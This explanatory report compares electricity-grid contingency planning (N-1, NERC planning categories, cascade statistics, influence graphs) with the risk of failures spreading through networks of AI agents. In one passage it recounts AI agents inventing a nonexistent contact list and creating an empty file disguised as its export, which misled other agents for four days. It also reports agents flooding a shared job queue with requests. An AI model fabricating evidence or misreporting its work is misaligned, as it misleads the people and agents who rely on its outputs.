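# Planning networks of AI agents to survive failures, as power grids do

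## What grids, trading systems and AI agent networks have in common

Contingency planning means working out in advance what would happen to a system if a particular part failed, and running the system so that it would cope. Electricity grid operators have done this for decades. Their best-known rule is that the loss of any single line or generator must not bring down the rest. More recently, AI researchers have described similar chains of failure among AI agents, programs built on an AI model that take actions through tools or messages rather than only answering questions. An agent network is a set of agents that depend on each other's outputs or on the same models, data and services. It is still unclear how much of the grid operators' contingency planning would work on such a network.

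### How a grid works

A transmission grid connects generators to customers through a mesh of high-voltage lines. The lines store almost no energy, so generators must always supply as much power as customers draw. If a large power station stops, the remaining generators slow down a little and the frequency of the alternating current drops. Reserve plants then have to fill the gap quickly. If they cannot, the last resort is load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some demand so that the grid can serve the rest. Capitanescu's 2023 survey of major blackouts gives the European disturbance of 2006 as an example. Overloaded lines tripped one after another until the grid split into three pieces, and automatic load shedding then kept supply and demand in balance within each piece.

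Every line also has a rating, the most power it can carry without overheating. Operators have limited control over how much power each line carries, because power divides among all available paths according to their electrical properties. When one line goes out of service, its share shifts to the others almost at once.

Lines and generators are guarded by protection systems, which are automatic equipment or software that disconnects a component to prevent damage. For instance, a relay measures the current on a line and opens a switch when the current passes a set limit. This saves the line but shifts its load onto neighbouring lines, which can endanger the whole system. Relays also sometimes disconnect lines by mistake. The 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which left 25 million people without power for 13 hours, began when a defective relay disconnected a healthy line at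 peak load.

In grid planning, a component is anything whose failure engineers consider on its own, such as a line or a generator. In an agent network, it can be an agent, a model provider or a shared memory. A contingency is a specified failure that engineers test the system against. The N-1 criterion requires a system of N components to keep working within its limits after losing any one of them. Engineers check this by simulating the losses one at a time. A system that meets the criterion is not guaranteed to withstand an N-k contingency, in which k components fail at once, or one after another before operators have readjusted the system.

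The N-1 rule is a compromise, because securing a grid against every possible combination of failures would, as Capitanescu points out, cost too much, if it were physically possible at all. But he counts most blackouts as avoidable, because he finds that the operators either had not met N-1 when the trouble began or had handled the first failure badly. That record is the best reason to consider the rule as a model for other systems, though it also shows that a rule everyone accepts on paper has repeatedly gone unmet.

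Large failures happen in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a cascade, each failure makes further failures more likely. In a common-cause failure, one fault or condition makes several supposedly separate components fail together, even if none of them affects another. The 1999 blackout in southern Brazil involved both. Lightning struck a substation and simultaneously disconnected most of the lines that met there, which was a common-cause failure. The failure then cascaded, as many generators shut down because they had no lines left to carry their power.

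### Systems without wires

Automated trading shares some of this structure. Trading programs at different firms buy and sell on the same exchanges, and each program's orders move the prices that the others take as input. No operator designed this network, and the firms' programs aren't directly connected, but a disturbance can still spread through it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when about $1 trillion of value temporarily vanished from US stock markets. Algorithmic trading contributed to the crash. The programs involved were far simpler than today's AI agents, so the crash is evidence of how coupled automatic systems behave, but we can learn little from it about language models.

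Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a present-day example of an agent network. Researchers at the company, which makes the Claude models, had groups of 10 to 80 agents write a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all of them shared a message forum and a code repository, which together served as the group's memory. In one version, the researchers designated one agent as "CEO" and told the others to take their assignments from it. Engineers usually call such an agent an orchestrator.

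Besides its agents, such a network can lose its forum, its repository, its model, or the servers on which the provider runs the model. Some of these losses do much more damage than others. A group of 80 agents that loses one worker loses about an eightieth of its labour. If it loses the orchestrator, the other 79 agents no longer receive assignments, and if the model becomes unavailable, all work stops. A business running such a network might pay for a second model provider as redundancy, which means a spare or duplicate component that can take over from a failed one or outvote it.

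The games were poor however the researchers organised the agents. With two older models, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the shared version fell steeply as the group grew from 10 agents to 80, often because the changes conflicted. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, got most of their changes in, but largely by avoiding each other's files. Agents that rarely touch each other's work have fewer ways to spoil it, but there is also less reason to have them work together. Power grids involve a similar trade-off, because the connections that let regions help each other also let failures spread between them.

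Reid and colleagues asked representatives of online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents how common agent networks were outside the laboratory in mid-2026. They found that many organisations had several agents, but deliberate coordination between agents was rare. The main exception was programming, where commercial tools routinely start worker agents to work on parts of a job in parallel. In some customer-service systems, a routing agent passes a query to a specialist agent, but usually only once, and often only one agent is active at a time. Agents working for different employees also interacted by accident through shared documents, calendars and code.

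This covered only a selection of firms and would not capture what AI developers run internally. Anthropic, for example, had 45 coordinating agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, and the Mythos Preview group found 266. Whether agent networks are "rare" also depends on what counts as one. Two agents that never exchange a message still belong to one network if both stop working when the same provider does. An earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), called it the status quo for all the agents in a system to run on the same base model, since making them different costs money and gives up the convenience of a standard. So dependence on common services is probably much more widespread than coordination by design, and a firm may have an agent network without having planned one.

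### Three ways a failure spreads

Failures travel through these systems by different routes, and a precaution against one route may do nothing about another.

One way failures spread is by shifting work from a failed part to others, which then overload. In the 2003 Italian blackout, contact with a tree knocked out a line in Switzerland, and its load overloaded two other Swiss lines. The Swiss operator tried to relieve them but was too slow, and they tripped. The power Italy had been importing through Switzerland then shifted to the lines from France, which overloaded and tripped within seconds. Italy was cut off with far too little generation, and 56 million people lost power, some for 16 hours.

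In an agent network, the equivalent would be an orchestrator giving a stalled agent's tasks to agents that are already busy, or software redirecting every request from a failed model provider to a second provider without the capacity to handle them. Reid and colleagues describe a related hypothetical case in which a team of agents shares a fixed daily allowance of calls to an outside service. Each agent uses the service freely, the allowance runs out early, and all of them stall, including those that used very little. These agents are coupled in the same way, through a shared capacity that they can exhaust, although none has taken on another's work.

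Failure can also spread as wrong information that one part accepts and passes on. The clearest case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment by the research project AI Digest. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents that share a goal, have memory files and their own virtual computers, and can communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. In mid-2025 four of the agents were organising an event. As Reid and colleagues recount it, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Claude Sonnet, asked to look the list up, created an empty file whose name made it look like an export of those contacts. The other agents treated the file as evidence that the list was real and searched for four days, while people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

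Every component, including the agents and the file system, kept running throughout those four days, and a test that switched the parts off one by one would have found nothing wrong. The agents also came from different companies, so a mixture of models did not prevent the error from spreading ("When agents accept and pass on errors" covers how often agents catch such errors). Grids offer only a loose parallel. During the British blackout of 2019, three small gas-fired plants shut down because of a false signal that they were running too fast. The plants acted on bad information but did not pass it on to other plants as fact, whereas agents routinely use one another's output as input.

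In the remaining route, many parts react the same way to one signal. The British blackout began when lightning disconnected a line. Several wind farms, connected to the grid through similar power electronics, shut down in response to the disturbance. No wind farm caused another to stop, but their combined loss left the country short of generation, which changed conditions for everyone else on the grid.

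AI agents seem particularly prone to this, because copies of one model given similar instructions tend to do similar things. In an early run of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of the code the same name, which was harmless. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed job queues for a system of limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and one run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different makers. It still expects them to resemble each other more than people would in the same position.

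Real events mix these routes. The job queue jammed because the agents behaved alike and caused an overload. The British blackout combined a common reaction among the wind farms with a false signal at the gas plants. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because they need different remedies. Spare capacity can absorb transferred work, but it doesn't correct a false belief, and a spare that is another copy of the same model may react the same way as the others.

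### Where the comparison came from

Hammond, Chan and colleagues drew this comparison in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025), when they still described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare. They listed power blackouts, flash crashes, ecosystem collapse and political unrest as examples of what can go wrong in networks but not in disconnected systems. They expected networks of AI agents to be faster and more densely connected than the human networks they replace, and larger because software is easy to copy. They added that if most agents are built on a handful of models, those models become critical points, and their flaws will appear in many places at once.

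Hammond and colleagues' report draws on grid research showing that the lines most likely to bring a network down are not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded. If that holds for agents too, planners will have to test for dangerous components rather than just look for the busiest ones. But the report's comparison is short. Its remedies for network failures include monitoring, simulation, varied models, gradual release of updates and better security for the most critical systems, but not a pass-or-fail standard like N-1.

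The Gradient Institute's 2025 report on corporate risk management came close to such a test, although it mentions a power grid only as an example of a place where agents might work. Its central claim is that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. Reid and colleagues imagined a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. A second agent buys materials for the larger figure, a third rearranges the factory, and a fourth books lorries and warehouses. They recommended planting that error in an isolated copy of the system and measuring the financial loss. They also recommended listing every capability for which the system has no backup. Grid engineers would call the planted error a contingency, meaning a specified failure that is tested before it happens, and the list is a first step towards an N-1 study.

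Some parts of contingency planning have already appeared in work on AI agents, but the full discipline requires more: a complete list of components, a way to predict the effects of losing each one, agreed limits that separate a tolerable state from a failed one, protection systems and load shedding for when the prediction is wrong, and someone with the authority to insist on all this. Even the first requirement may be hard to meet. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that interacting agents create dependencies that are hard to comprehend, which would make the cascading effects of a cyber-incident harder to predict and plan for. A grid operator has a map of the lines, but an organisation whose agents can call new tools, start further agents and consult outside services may not have a map that stays accurate for a day. Which parts of contingency planning transfer to agents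 depends on how much of it can be done without an accurate map, and on whether rules written for components that stop working can be extended to components that keep running but give wrong results.

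## How a grid is planned to survive any single loss

A grid operator's map of the network is also a computer model, from which engineers can calculate how much power each line would carry under given conditions. They can therefore test the loss of a line without disconnecting it. The steps of such a study are much the same on every grid:

1. Model the system: its lines, transformers and generators, their limits, and the demand at each place.
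2. List the contingencies, such as the loss of each line and each generator.
3. Take one contingency, remove the lost components from the model, and calculate the flows and voltages that would result.
4. Compare those flows and voltages with the limits.
5. If any limit is exceeded, change the plan or the pattern of generation until none is.
6. Repeat the study when conditions change.

Planners and control-room operators both follow these steps, but they have different remedies. Planners model forecast conditions up to about ten years ahead, and if the model shows an overload, they can propose a new line or a larger transformer. Operators work with whatever is in service that day. Their software estimates the present state of the grid from measurements and runs through the contingency list every few minutes (North American operators must make such an assessment at least once every 30 minutes).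 Operators can change the output of generators, switch equipment in or out and, if nothing else works, shed load. A well-planned grid still needs the operators' check, because a line may be out for repair on a day when demand exceeds the forecast.

### Estimating the effect of a loss

Solving the full equations of a large grid for thousands of contingencies takes a lot of computing, so engineers often start with a linear estimate. If line *k* goes out of service, the flow on another line *l* becomes

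f′ₗ = fₗ + dₗₖ × fₖ

Here fₗ and fₖ are the flows on the two lines before the loss, and f′ₗ is the flow on *l* afterwards. dₗₖ is a distribution factor, the share of the lost line's flow that moves to *l*. It depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties, but not on how much power they carry, so engineers can calculate it once and reuse it until the layout changes.

A grid of three identical lines shows how this works. The lines form a triangle with corners A, B and C, called buses, and each line is rated at 80 megawatts (MW). A generator at A sends 90 MW to customers at B. The power splits between the direct line AB and the detour through C. The detour is two lines long, so it opposes the flow twice as strongly and carries half as much power. The direct line therefore carries 60 MW and the detour 30 MW, which keeps every line comfortably within its rating.

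If the direct line fails, all of its 60 MW moves to the detour. The distribution factor is therefore 1 for both detour lines, and each ends up carrying 30 + 1 × 60 = 90 MW, which is 10 MW over its rating. If a detour line fails instead, its 30 MW moves to the direct line, which then also carries 90 MW. Whichever line fails, a single path has to carry the whole transfer, so A can send at most 80 MW while meeting the N-1 criterion. The intact triangle could carry 120 MW, because the direct line takes two-thirds of the transfer and would then be exactly at its 80 MW rating.

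Adding a second detour through a new corner D, using two more of the same lines, makes the result less obvious. Half the power now takes the direct line and a quarter takes each detour, so the intact network can carry 160 MW. If the direct line fails, each detour picks up half of its flow, and the network can still carry 160 MW. But if a line on one of the detours fails, two-thirds of its flow moves to the direct line, which was already the busiest. This reduces the secure transfer to 120 MW, which is 40 MW less than an engineer would have approved after testing only the failure of the busiest line.

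The linear estimate ignores voltage and the power that lines lose as heat, and it cannot be used when a failure cuts the grid in two, because the lost flow has no other path. It also describes the grid only after it has settled, so it misses any generators that fall out of step with each other in the first few seconds. Engineers therefore use it to pick out worrying cases, which they examine with fuller simulations. Even so, it gives grid planners a large advantage over anyone planning an agent network, where no physical law determines which agents take over a failed agent's work.

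### Acting before or after the failure

Suppose an operator finds the original triangle carrying 90 MW. Preventive action means reducing the transfer to 80 MW before any line fails and having a generator at B supply the other 10 MW. Corrective action means leaving the transfer at 90 MW and being ready to reduce it quickly if a line fails.

Corrective action is possible because a line takes time to overheat. Many lines have a short-term rating above their continuous one. If the lines in the triangle could each carry 95 MW for 15 minutes, and the generator at B could reliably add 10 MW within 10 minutes, the operator could accept the 90 MW transfer.

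Preventive security and corrective action differ in cost. Deciding how much each generator should produce is called dispatch. In security-constrained dispatch, the operator looks for the cheapest pattern of generation that keeps every flow within its limit, both on the intact grid and after each contingency on the list. Suppose power in the triangle costs $20 per megawatt-hour at A and $50 at B. Taking all 90 MW from A costs $1,800 an hour, while taking 80 MW from A and 10 MW from B costs $2,100. Preventive security therefore adds $300 an hour, whether or not a line ever fails. Corrective action saves that money in nearly every hour, but it fails if the generator at B does not start when the operator needs it.

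The calculation is much larger on a real grid. With 5,000 lines and 5,000 contingencies, there are about 25 million limits, but the software can leave most of them out because the power flows never come close to them.

N-1 also leaves some capacity idle. In the triangle, this is 40 of the 120 MW, or a third. With the second detour, it is 40 of 160 MW, or a quarter. For *n* identical lines side by side, the idle share is 1/*n*, so two lines leave half of their combined capacity idle and ten leave a tenth. The rule therefore idles a smaller share of a dense network than of a sparse one. A business that wants either of two model providers to be able to carry all its agents has to leave half of their combined capacity idle, like the grid with two lines. The idle capacity also helps a grid company take a line out for maintenance without cutting anyone off.

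### Preparing for the next failure

A grid that has survived one loss may not survive another. Suppose the network with two detours is carrying its secure maximum of 120 MW when a line on one detour fails. The flow on the direct line rises to exactly 80 MW and nothing overloads, so the network has passed the N-1 test. But it has been reduced to the original triangle, which can securely carry only 80 MW and is now carrying 120 MW. If the direct line fails next, all 120 MW will flow through lines rated at 80 MW.

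The operator therefore has to readjust the system, here by cutting the transfer to 80 MW and getting another 40 MW from generators at B. Engineers write N-1-1 for two losses with a readjustment between them, and N-2 for two losses without one. The same two lines fail in both cases, but the grid copes only if the operator has time to readjust between the failures. In the Italian blackout of 2003, the Swiss operator was still making such a readjustment when the next line tripped.

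### What the North American standard requires

In North America this kind of planning is compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standard for planners is *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001-5.1).

Planners must assess their part of the high-voltage grid every year. Their model must include existing equipment, planned changes, forecast demand, contracted transfers and the generation needed to meet demand. They study peak demand in year one or two and in year five, a period of lower demand, and at least one later year. They must also vary their assumptions, such as those about demand or generator retirements, enough to make a measurable difference. If a replacement for a major transformer could take a year or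 more to arrive, they must check how the grid would perform without that transformer. They can reuse an older study, but normally only if it is no more than five years old and nothing material has changed.

The standard sorts the events planners must prepare for into eight categories, P0 to P7. The most important difference between them is whether the plan may rely on cutting off customers. After any contingency, planners may accept that some customers lose power because the protection system disconnects the equipment serving them. The table shows when planners may also cut off other customers to relieve the rest of the grid. A fault here is a short circuit, a breaker is a switch that can interrupt one, and a busbar is the conductor in a substation where lines meet.

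| Category | What fails | May the plan cut off other customers? |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | No |
| P1 | One generator, line, transformer, voltage-support device or pole of a direct-current line | No, with a narrow exception |
| P2 | A line section opens without a fault, or a fault occurs on a busbar or inside a breaker | Open line section: no, with a narrow exception. Fault: no above 300 kV, yes at lower voltages. Fault in a breaker that ties two busbars together: yes |
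| P3 | A generator and then, after readjustment, another single component | No, with a narrow exception |
| P4 | A fault, and a breaker that sticks closed | No above 300 kV, yes at lower voltages. If the stuck breaker ties two busbars together: yes |
| P5 | A fault, and a part of the protection system that has no duplicate | No above 300 kV, yes at lower voltages |
| P6 | A line, transformer, voltage-support device or direct-current pole and then, after readjustment, another of these | Yes |
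| P7 | Two neighbouring lines on the same towers, or both poles of a direct-current line | Yes |

The rules for interrupting firm transmission service (deliveries the grid company has contracted to make) follow nearly the same pattern. The narrow exception lets US planners plan to cut off at most 75 MW of demand, after openly consulting those affected.

Even where the table has a "yes", the plan must keep equipment within its ratings and voltages within their limits. The grid must stay stable, without cascading failures or an uncontrolled breakup into separate pieces. Planners may use load shedding to meet these requirements. They may also count on readjustments, such as changing generator output, if operators can finish them within the time that the equipment ratings allow.

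So the standard goes further than the usual summary of N-1. One lightning strike on a tower can take out two lines, and one stuck breaker can force other breakers to disconnect a whole section of a substation. In P4, P5 and P7, planners have to treat the resulting group of losses as a single contingency. To do this, they need a list of components and also need to know which ones share a tower, a breaker or a relay.

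NERC requires planners to simulate only the events in these categories that they expect to have the more severe effects, and to record their reasons for choosing them. This keeps the work manageable, but planners must be able to tell in advance which losses are dangerous. The network with two detours shows how they can misjudge this.

The simulation must also remove everything that the protection system would disconnect before an operator could step in. It must then include the generators that would trip because of low voltage and the lines that would trip because their relays had reached their limits. Suppose the relays in the triangle open any line carrying more than 85 MW. Losing the direct line would overload the detour by 10 MW, and the relays would then open the detour too, leaving B with no supply from A. A study that left out the relays would show only the overload.

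Planners must also consult their neighbours, so that each contingency list includes failures on adjacent grids that could affect their own. They send their assessment to those neighbours within 90 days of completing it, and if a neighbour sends documented comments, the planners have another 90 days to reply. A study confined to one country's grid would miss an event like the Italian blackout, which began in Switzerland.

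The list of extreme events beyond P7 includes two losses in quick succession with no time to readjust, and the loss of a whole substation, every generator at a power station, or all the lines along one route. Some entries are single causes that affect equipment across a region, such as a hurricane, a cyber attack, the failure of a gas pipeline that supplies many plants, or a shared design problem that shuts down several nuclear plants.

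Planners simulate the extreme events they expect to be most severe. If a simulation results in a cascade, they must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful, but they do not have to implement any. This is the standard's main concession to cost, and it applies to some of the events most likely to cause a very large blackout (see "Where the single-failure test falls short").

When the grid fails a test for an event in P0 to P7, planners must write a corrective action plan that lists each deficiency and how to remove it. They don't need a plan if the problem appears in only a single variation of their assumptions. The remedy might be new equipment, a change to the protection system, automatic disconnection of a generator after a particular failure, or an operating procedure. Planners review the plan every year. If events outside their control delay a remedy, they may temporarily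 rely on cutting off customers where the standard would otherwise forbid it, as long as they document the reasons and are working to resolve the problem.

### When the protection system fails too

Normally a relay detects a fault and signals a breaker, which isolates the fault in roughly a tenth of a second. In category P4, the signal arrives but the breaker sticks. In P5, part of the protection system fails, so the signal may never be sent. In either case, protection elsewhere has to clear the fault, which usually takes longer and disconnects more of the grid.

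The concern behind the current version of P5 goes back to three disturbances. Le and Kidney's *TPL-001-5.1 P5 Contingencies and Auditor Expectations* lists them as the Westwing outage of June 2004, the Broad River disturbance of August 2007 and the PacifiCorp East disturbance of February 2008. In the Westwing outage, near Phoenix, a relay failure left a fault on the grid for more than half a minute, and all three reactors at the Palo Verde nuclear plant shut down. In 2009 NERC warned the industry that a single point of failure in the protection system had caused each of the three disturbances. FERC took up the problem in 2011.

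Earlier versions of P5 covered only certain types of relay. Planners must now consider four kinds of component wherever there is no duplicate: the relay, the communication link that some protection schemes need, the substation's direct-current supply, and the control circuit that runs from that supply to the breaker. Le and Kidney point out that a failure of the supply can disable all the protection in a substation, including the backup. A battery charger does not count as a spare for the battery. Faults in the control circuit can go unnoticed until the next periodic test.

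A company can use a single relay without a duplicate if the simulation shows that the grid would cope with the relay's failure. The rule also exempts some components, including the communication link and the direct-current supply, if equipment monitors them and reports problems to a control centre. The reasoning is that a fault someone notices quickly is about as unlikely to do harm as a fault in a component with a spare. This seems useful for systems where duplicates are expensive, though it only helps with failures that the monitoring can detect.

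The corrections need not be expensive either. In November 2025 PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, recommended about $2.4 million of substation upgrades to remove P5 violations. That is a small sum for a transmission company, but it covers only one round of recommendations, not the overall cost of the rule.

Under the same revision, planners can no longer ignore a planned maintenance outage only because it is short. They had been able to leave out outages shorter than six months, and FERC was concerned that this excluded important equipment.

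Progress on P5 has been slow. FERC approved the new version in January 2020, and it took effect in July 2023. Since July 2025, planners have had to prepare corrective action plans for the revised P5 events. The requirement becomes fully enforceable only in July 2029, 25 years after the Westwing outage.

### The next version

TPL-001-5.1 is almost certainly still the standard that applies in December 2026, although a successor, TPL-001-6, is close to completion. *NERC Standards Review Forum (NSRF) Public Meeting Agenda* (2026), from Texas RE, the body that oversees grid reliability in most of Texas, reports that the successor passed its ballot with 87.5% approval. NERC's board was due to consider it in October 2026, before it went to the regulators. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026) did not include it in an August list of standards with a future effective date. Version 5 took more than a year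 to go from NERC's board to FERC's approval, and over three more years to take effect.

The revision responds to a change in what is connected to the grid. Solar farms, batteries and many wind farms feed in their power through inverters, electronic devices whose response to a disturbance depends largely on their control software and settings. NERC's *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies* (2025) calls their rapid spread a significant risk to reliability, and FERC set November 2026 as the deadline for filing a new or revised standard. During the work, WECC (2025), the equivalent body for western North America, published slides proposing that planning studies cover how these plants perform under stress and whether they stay connected through a disturbance. Such a study would need to predict events like the sudden loss of wind power during the British blackout of 2019.

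Extreme heat and cold have a separate standard, NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*, which took effect in April 2026. According to Coyne, planners have until April 2030 to complete the first assessments.

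## When a failed part's work overloads its neighbours

In the triangle of three lines, one failure could black out B because the lost line's power had only one other path. A real grid has many paths. The displaced power may flow through lines that have room for it, or it may overload a line, which then trips and leaves a larger load for the rest. How far the failures spread depends on how much spare capacity the surviving parts have and how evenly the extra load falls on them.

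### What a margin buys

Suppose each part of a system has a capacity of (1 + *a*) times its normal load, where *a* is the margin. A margin of 0.2 lets each part carry 20% more than usual. If *n* identical parts share the work equally, N-1 requires leaving 1/*n* of capacity idle, which is a margin of 1/(*n* − 1), or about 11% for ten servers. A slightly smaller margin can be as bad as none. If ten servers have a margin of 10% and one fails, the load on the other nine exceeds their capacity, and if overloaded servers stop, all nine stop too.

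On most real networks the loads are far from equal. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) models this case. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic, such as data or energy, along the shortest path between them. A node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it, and its capacity is again (1 + *a*) times its load on the intact network. Motter and Lai removed one node and rerouted the traffic along the new shortest paths. They then removed every node whose load exceeded its capacity, rerouted the traffic again, and continued until no more nodes failed. Finally, they measured the size of the largest group of nodes that could still reach each other.

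They tried this on artificial networks and on maps of the internet and the western US power grid. Some of the artificial networks were scale-free, meaning that most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many.

| Network | Node removed | Margin *a* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free, about 2 links per node | One of the most heavily loaded | 0.2 | More than 60% of nodes fail or lose contact |
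| The same | One of the most heavily loaded | 1 | The largest group shrinks by more than 20% |
| Scale-free, about 3 links per node | A key node | 0.05 | Less than 10% of the largest group remains |
| Exactly 3 links per node | Any | 0.05 | No cascade |
| The internet, with each operator's network as a node | A key node | Up to 0.4 | More than 20% of nodes lose contact |
| Western US power grid | One of the most heavily loaded | 1 | Less than half of the largest group remains |

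A margin of 1 means that every node can carry twice its normal load. Motter and Lai regard this as unrealistically generous, but it still did not protect the power grid, because each node's spare capacity is proportional to its own normal load. A node that normally carries 10 paths has room for only 10 more, but it may receive 100 when a hub with thousands of paths fails. Where all nodes have the same number of links, no single failure shifts that much traffic onto other nodes. In random networks of that kind, any margin above zero is enough in theory, according to the review *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007).

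When Motter and Lai removed a node at random from their model, large cascades were rare, because most nodes carry little traffic. Real grids also survive most failures without trouble. But the model is less reliable for identifying which nodes are dangerous, because it sends all traffic along shortest paths, whereas electric power spreads over every available path.

### How many failures follow from one

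Motter and Lai's model needs a complete map of the network, while a branching process needs only counts. It treats failures as a family tree, in which each failure causes some number of further failures in the next step, possibly none. The average of that number is the propagation rate, *r*. One failure leads on average to *r* failures in the next step, *r*² in the step after that, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the average total, including the original failure, is

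1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

This is 2 at *r* = 0.5 and 10 at *r* = 0.9. At *r* = 1 or above the sum has no limit, and a cascade can continue until it runs out of components.

Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. In the usual version of the model, the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that it causes none is *e*^(−*r*). At *r* = 0.9, 41% of cascades end with the first failure, while a few involve more than a hundred. An operator who has seen only short cascades therefore can't conclude that the propagation rate is low.

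In *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, Dobson and Carreras (2010) estimated the rate from 8,864 automatic line outages that a North American utility had recorded over ten years. They grouped the outages by time alone. They counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came more than an hour after the previous one, because operators usually finish responding within an hour. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute marked a new step, because automatic protection finishes acting within a minute. This gave 5,227 cascades, most of which ended at the first step.

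The 6,254 initial outages led to 1,143 in the next step, so the propagation rate was 1,143/6,254, or 0.18. Those 1,143 led to another 434, a rate of 0.38. The rate rose to 0.52 and then 0.68 in the following steps, and seemed to level off at about 0.75, although few cascades lasted long enough to measure it well. The average over all steps was 0.29, which by the formula means 1.4 outages in total for each initial one, compared with four if the rate were 0.75 throughout.

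The rise is likely because N-1 planning makes a grid robust to the first outage but not to those that follow, according to *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015). Dobson and Carreras also calculated that lowering the rate in the early steps prevents more large cascades than lowering it later, which is an argument for fast automatic responses.

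The rate also depends on conditions. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) reports, from 14 years of outages, an average rate of 0.55 in cascades with a weather-related outage and 0.13 in the others. At peak hours it was 0.36, compared with 0.25 at other times. The 0.55 for weather partly reflects common causes, because a storm can knock out five lines within an hour without any of them affecting another, and this method counts the result as a cascade. Long cascades are also more likely to include at least one outage with a weather code, which raises the average for the weather group.

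Using the same kind of records, Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found that the chance of a cascade lasting exactly *k* steps falls roughly as 1/*k*³. From this he calculated that about 0.5% of cascades, and 3.7% of those during storms, last ten steps or more. About 16% of cascades get past the first step. If every later step also had a 16% chance of leading to another, only about one cascade in 15 million would last ten steps or more, instead of one in 200. Multiplying the odds of separate failures can therefore underestimate the risk of a long cascade by several orders of magnitude.

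### Why the next failure may be far away

A branching process predicts how many components fail, but not which ones. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) located successive outages on a map of the grid to see whether they spread to neighbouring lines. In 23% of steps the same line tripped again after coming back into service, in 17% the next outage was on a neighbouring line, and in the remaining 60% it was farther away. Half of the steps covered more than 100 miles of line, and one in eight covered more than 400.

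An influence graph shows which failures tend to follow which, rather than how components are wired together. Its nodes are components, and an arrow from line *i* to line *j* gives the probability that *j* fails in the step after *i*. Researchers build the graph by estimating how many further failures each component's loss causes on average, and how those failures are distributed among the other components. Components that fail one after another in a cascade are therefore neighbours on the influence graph, even if they are far apart on the physical grid.

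Hines and colleagues built their graph from simulated cascades because large real ones are rare. They used an N-1 secure model of the Polish grid at its winter peak and removed every possible pair of its 2,896 lines and transformers in turn. Of the 4.2 million pairs, 3,170 (about one in 1,300) caused at least one further outage. Most components had a propagation rate of zero, but a few had very high rates.

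They then used the graph to choose ten lines and doubled the power each could carry. The propagation rate after the first step fell from 0.92 to 0.79. By the formula, this reduces the average total from 12.5 failures to fewer than 5. In the new simulations, cascades of 50 or more outages became 94% less likely. Strengthening ten lines chosen by a conventional ranking, based on how much harm each line's loss does as a first failure, helped much less. In 614 severe cases, the average loss of supply fell from 5,910 MW to 3,682 MW with the conventional choice and to 1,324 MW with the influence graph.

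The two methods disagree because the lines that start cascades can differ from the lines that prolong them. In a small example with six buses, the loss of one line led to almost four further outages on average, but no other outage caused that line to fail, so strengthening it against overload would not have shortened any cascade. An N-1 study identifies lines that are dangerous to lose from an intact grid, but it may overlook lines that matter only once a cascade has begun.

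Zhou, Dobson and colleagues (2019), in *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data*, used 14 years of real outages instead. The simplest way to estimate an arrow's probability is to count. If line 1 fails in three cascades and line 3 alone comes next in one of them, the arrow from 1 to 3 gets a probability of one-third. Lines that fail within the same minute form a separate node, because the records don't show which of them led to the next outage. Real data include mechanisms that a simulation might omit, such as unexpected responses by automatic controls. But they also include the effects of bad weather, so an arrow shows only that one outage tends to follow another. If a storm causes both outages, preventing the first will not prevent the second.

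Failures can also cross from one kind of network to another. Buldyrev and colleagues, in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), modelled two networks that depend on each other, as power stations and communication equipment might. Each node works only if its partner in the other network works and it remains connected to the main part of its own network. Failures in one network disable partners in the other, which cuts off more nodes there and disables their partners in turn. Such a pair can collapse abruptly where a single network would shrink gradually. However, the model leaves out how power flows, and Hines and colleagues object to grid models in which failures simply spread from a node to its neighbours. Lines fail about ten times as often as whole substations, which are the nodes in such models, and the next line to fail may be hundreds of kilometres away.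 Measures based only on the wiring can therefore identify very different weak points from those found by simulating power flows. Grids do depend on their computers, though, as a blackout in 2003 showed.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The blackout of August 14, 2003 began on the grid of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. It affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand across eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructs that afternoon in detail.

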